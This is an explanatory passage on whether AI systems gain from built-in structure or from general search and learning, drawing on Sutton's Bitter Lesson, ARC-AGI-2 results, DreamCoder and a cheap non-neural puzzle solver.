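Richard Sutton, who helped to define options, argued against building much structure into AI systems in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He wrote that researchers have repeatedly tried to build their own understanding of a subject, such as chess or Go, into their programs, and that general methods of search and learning have overtaken those programs as computing became cheaper. If this pattern continues, hand-designed libraries, hint writers and skill finders will help for a while and then become unnecessary.

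The history of ARC-AGI-2 mostly supports this. In December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's added software scored well above the best model without such help. Less than a year later, several general models scored above 90 percent.

Ellis and colleagues, writing a year after Sutton's essay, argue for building in some structure. They accept that a system might learn everything from almost nothing, but note that DreamCoder needed about a year of total processor time to rediscover basic programming functions that any programmer could have supplied. They recommend starting with a small set of widely useful tools and letting the system learn the specialised ones. DreamCoder fits Sutton's advice better than a program of hand-written rules does, because it finds its own library by search and learning.

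Built-in structure can also make a system extremely cheap to run. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a solver with no neural network. It searches for short programs that explain a puzzle, using a few built-in ideas about objects and patterns. It solved 13.33 percent of a public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each, over 5,000 times less than the best competition entries of 2025. Combined with the previous year's winning neural system, it scored 31.53 percent on the competition leaderboard. Case and Danger do not recommend abandoning neural networks, and a score of 13 percent is far behind current models. Their result supports only the claim that some built-in structure can save a great deal of computing on the problems it suits.

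The strongest general models now create much of this structure themselves. GPT-6 Astra devised its own shorthand and its own program for predicting patrols. This favours Sutton's view that systems should discover the parts themselves rather than have people design them, but it also suggests that explicit, reusable parts remain useful even to a very capable model. How useful they are after a game ends is less clear. Researchers could find out by letting an agent build up files over one set of games, then comparing its performance on unfamiliar games with that of a copy that starts with no files and has the same total computing budget.
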